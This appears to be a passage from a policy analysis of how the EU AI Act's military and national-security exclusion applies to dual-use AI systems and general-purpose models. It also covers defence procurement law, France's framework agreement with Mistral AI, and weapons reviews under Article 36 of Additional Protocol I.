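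Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope* reproduces the legal text, which excludes systems only "in so far" as their supply or use is exclusively for these purposes. The Act can therefore cover one use of a system but not another. Recital 24, in the Act's preamble, explains how this works.

| Situation | Does the Act apply? | Who must ensure compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| A company supplies a system only for military use, and the army uses it only for that | No | Nobody |
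| A company sells one system for both military and police use | Yes, but not to the military use | The company |
| Police borrow a military system | Yes, to the police use | The police |
| An army uses a civilian product | Not to the army's use | The company, for its civilian sales |

Suppose an army has software that finds and identifies people in drone video, and the police borrow it for a football match. According to the European Commission, even temporary police use brings the system within the Act, and the police must verify that it complies before using it. If the software recognized faces in real time, the Act's ban on most police use of that technology would already apply. Once the high-risk rules also apply, the police might find that the supplier never wrote the required documents, or that the army classified them.

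A civilian use does not always lead to a test. If the army used the software to search for flood survivors, the Act would cover that humanitarian use but would impose few duties unless the use fell into one of the high-risk categories.

An army can also benefit from a civilian assessment that the law does not require for military use. If a notified body has assessed an AI tool that reads X-rays, a military hospital can buy the same tool and rely on the certificate, at least for similar patients and equipment.

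### Does the exclusion cover the model?

The Act's duties for general-purpose AI apply to models, while most of its other rules apply to systems, as *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) points out. The military exclusion mentions only "AI systems", whereas the exclusions for scientific research and for testing before sale, in Articles 2(6) and 2(8), mention "AI systems or AI models". The European Commission's *Scope and objectives*, a set of questions and answers about the Act, also describes the military exemption as one for systems. The AI Office could argue that legislators knew how to exempt models and chose not to here.

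A developer could reply that the omission was an accident. The Commission's original draft had no rules for general-purpose models. The Council and Parliament added them later, when the military exclusion was already under discussion. ECNL (2022), a European organization that works on civil society law, quotes a compromise text from Slovenia's presidency of the Council that justified leaving military systems to international law.

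The developer could also rely on another sentence in Article 2(3), which is not limited to systems and prevents the whole Act from affecting member states' powers over national security. The Digital Omnibus of July 2026 amended other parts of Article 2 but left paragraph 3 unchanged, so the question remains open.

If a model is already on public sale, selling it to an army later does not remove the developer's existing duties. When the model has systemic risk, the army may benefit from the evaluation the developer already had to do, though that evaluation would not measure how well the model reads military reports.

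A developer might adapt its public model for an army by retraining it on classified documents and making it refuse fewer requests. If only the army used this version, the AI Office could still argue that it comes from the same training run as the public one, so the same duties apply. If the developer instead trained a separate model for the army, it could argue that it had never placed that model on the market. But a paid contract with a ministry is a commercial activity, and the Act contains no clear exception for a model with a single customer.

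**A model that a ministry trains for itself.** This model has the best chance of escaping the duties, because nobody has supplied it commercially.

Whether the exclusion applies could also depend on how the developer delivers the model. *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* (2025) notes that a model becomes part of an AI system when someone combines it with other components, such as a user interface. An army that buys a finished chatbot is buying a system. If it buys only API access and builds its own interface, the developer has supplied something closer to a bare model, which the exclusion does not mention.

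Even if the duties apply, the AI Office may struggle to enforce them. A government could refuse to let the Office examine a model trained on secrets, and the EU's Court of Justice would have to decide whether national security justified the refusal.

### What defense procurement law adds

Directive 2009/81/EC sets the EU's rules for buying military equipment and for security purchases that involve classified information. It requires governments to open larger contracts to fair competition, but lets them negotiate with bidders and set conditions on secrecy and reliable supply. It does not apply to contracts for intelligence activities.

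The directive does not require independent testing of AI. As with civilian purchases, a ministry can set technical specifications and accept a laboratory's test report as proof that a system meets them, for example that it rarely mistakes an ambulance for an army truck.

Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union can remove even the duty to hold a competition. It lets a member state take measures it considers necessary to protect its essential security interests connected with the production of or trade in arms. It also lets a state withhold information if disclosure would harm its essential security interests.

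The Court of Justice interprets the arms exemption narrowly. In a 2012 case about a turntable that the Finnish military had bought for electromagnetic measurements, it held that equipment that civilians could use in essentially the same way qualifies only if its maker specially designed or substantially modified it for military purposes. An ordinary chatbot subscription probably would not qualify, but a model retrained for electronic warfare might. A government that loses such a case has to follow the procurement rules, but those rules do not require it to test the model.

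In June 2025 the Commission proposed a package of reforms to make defense buying faster. One of them would double the contract value at which the directive applies to goods and services, which is now a little over €400,000. A €600,000 AI pilot would then no longer have to follow the directive. CMS's *Simplified procurement rules for defence and security procurement* (2026) reports that the Council wanted even more flexibility.

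In June 2026, negotiators reached a provisional agreement on the procurement part of the package, which the Council and Parliament still had to approve formally (PubAffairs Bruxelles, *Council and Parliament strike deal to boost EU defence industry and readiness*). The agreement also makes it easier to move military products between EU countries. The Good Lobby's *The EU Defence Omnibus is now law* (2026) warns that the package could weaken democratic oversight of arms transfers.

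These reforms change how governments award contracts and move equipment, but not how they test AI. Agence Europe's *EU Council and European Parliament negotiators agree on intra-EU transfers* reports that the Commission has also announced a fuller revision of the directive. That revision would be an obvious place to add a testing requirement for AI.

### France's agreement with Mistral AI

France's armed forces ministry awarded Mistral AI a three-year framework agreement on December 16, 2025, and announced it on January 8, 2026, according to Army Recognition's *France deploys Mistral AI across military to accelerate operational decision making*. A framework agreement sets general terms for any later orders. The ministry may therefore have signed before it knew every use of the models, in which case a single test at that stage could not have covered them all.

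The agreement gives the armed forces and the ministry's departments access to Mistral's models, software and services. Inside Telecom's *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* lists affiliated bodies that also have access, including the Atomic Energy Commission, the national aerospace research office and the navy's hydrographic service.

Some of these bodies also do civilian work. The Atomic Energy Commission designs nuclear warheads but also researches civilian energy, and merchant ships use the hydrographic service's charts. If the service used a Mistral system to update those charts, that use would not be exclusively military. Mistral therefore cannot assume that everything it supplies under the agreement is outside the Act, although the Act would impose few duties on most office uses.

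The ministry's AI agency, AMIAD, oversees the agreement. According to AASSDN's *AMIAD, une agence clé pour l'IA de défense*, the agency builds AI and deploys it throughout the armed forces, and is also the ministry's expert on whether AI is robust and safe. The French Ministry of the Armed Forces states that the agency's director reports to the minister through a committee that includes the chief of the defense staff and the head of arms procurement.

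AMIAD and Mistral AI also signed a cooperation agreement in March 2025, and the company's *Through AMIAD, the French Ministry of Defense is advancing research with Mistral* (2026) describes joint research on robotics and on models that combine text with images or other data. This partnership may give AMIAD's engineers better access to the models than most outside evaluators get, but a test by AMIAD would not count as independent because the agency is responsible for deploying the models.

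Neither the AI Act nor the procurement directive requires a defence ministry to publish evaluations of its military systems, so the lack of a public report would not prove that they were untested. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) describes a similar problem with defence AI rules. Governments often keep these rules unpublished, so outsiders cannot tell whether a rule is secret or does not exist.

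If the Code of Practice requires an outside evaluation of one of Mistral's public models, the ministry could ask for the results and then pay for a separate test of any version altered for military use.

France may soon find it easier to put new models into weapons and other equipment. La Lettre's *French military toughens procurement rules to speed shift to AI* (2026) reports that the arms procurement agency, the DGA, is reviewing its contract clauses and wants suppliers to build systems that can accept AI from start-ups and AMIAD, the defence ministry's AI agency. The military could then replace a poor model without replacing the equipment around it, but each new model could introduce new errors. The DGA could use the same review to require a test after every change of model.

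### Checks that remain under national and international law

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state to review any new weapon, means or method of warfare that it studies, develops, acquires or adopts. The state must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. All EU members are parties to the protocol. The United States is not, although the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons also calls for a legal review.

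A review under Article 36 can stop a weapon, because a state may not use one when the law forbids it. To decide whether a drone can distinguish soldiers from civilians, for example, reviewers need evidence of how often it confuses them. However, the protocol does not require a particular kind of test or a published result. It also does not require an outside reviewer, so a government can give the task to lawyers in the ministry that wants the weapon.

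The review also covers only part of military AI. Software that selects targets would normally need a review because it is part of a weapon, and there is a good argument for reviewing an assistant that recommends targets to an officer, but a chatbot that drafts personnel reports would not need one. A contract clause like the one Allenhöfer suggests could require a new review after a major update.

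In Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024), Plixavra Vogiatzoglou explains that EU data protection law exempts national security work only when it is purely governmental. The law may therefore still apply if an intelligence agency's system uses personal data that an internet company collected. A regulator could then examine whether using the data was lawful and necessary, but this would not establish how often the system identifies the wrong person.

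People harmed by a military or intelligence system may also be able to rely on the European Convention on Human Rights, which does not exclude national security. But a court case would come after the harm, and secrecy could prevent victims from learning that AI was involved.

### Should these systems be outside the Act?

Recital 24 justifies the exclusion on the grounds that national security is the sole responsibility of each member state under the EU treaties and that international law is a more suitable framework for lethal force. There is also a practical case for secrecy, since the technical file for a targeting system could show an enemy how to deceive it. Many of the national authorities that supervise hiring or benefits software would also lack staff with the right clearances.

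These are strong reasons to keep military systems away from ordinary market regulators, but they do not rule out independent testing. A government could give this testing to a separate office whose staff have security clearances, as the United States does for major weapon programs. Each member state is free to create such an office because national security remains a national responsibility.

Critics worry about systems that move between military, intelligence and police work. According to Vogiatzoglou, civil society groups including ECNL fear that governments will invoke national security for other activities, such as border management. EU countries' laws have no common definition of national security. Tech Policy Press' *EU's AI Act* notes that the Commission's guidelines add nothing to existing case law on whether police could use the exemption to avoid the Act's prohibitions.

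Case law sets some limits on what counts as national security. The Court of Justice defines it as protecting the essential functions of the state and the fundamental interests of society, including against terrorism. The definition does not cover road safety or the organization of the courts. The Court also distinguishes a serious threat that is present or foreseeable from the general risk of crime and disorder, which is a matter of public security. But a company selling software to detect terrorists cannot know which kind of threat its customer will face.

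The rule on dual-use systems reduces this problem. A company that sells the same software to an intelligence agency and the police has to comply with the Act, whichever customer buys first. But Recital 24 does not clearly address cases where an intelligence agency runs a system exclusively for national security and passes the resulting list of suspects to the police. The police would then act on the system's output without operating it.

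The Court could also narrow the exclusion itself. In its 2020 ruling in *La Quadrature du Net*, it held that EU law can apply when a government imposes duties on private companies in the name of national security. Vogiatzoglou argues that the AI Act conflicts with this ruling by exempting private operators as well as public ones. However, the Court might not extend the ruling to companies that choose to sell software to an army, because the case concerned telecommunications companies that were required to retain their customers' data.

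Vogiatzoglou doubts that many companies will build separate systems just to avoid the Act, since the market for them may be too small to be profitable. The argument is plausible for specialized products such as border surveillance systems, but less convincing for frontier models, because developers can adapt a model they have already trained.
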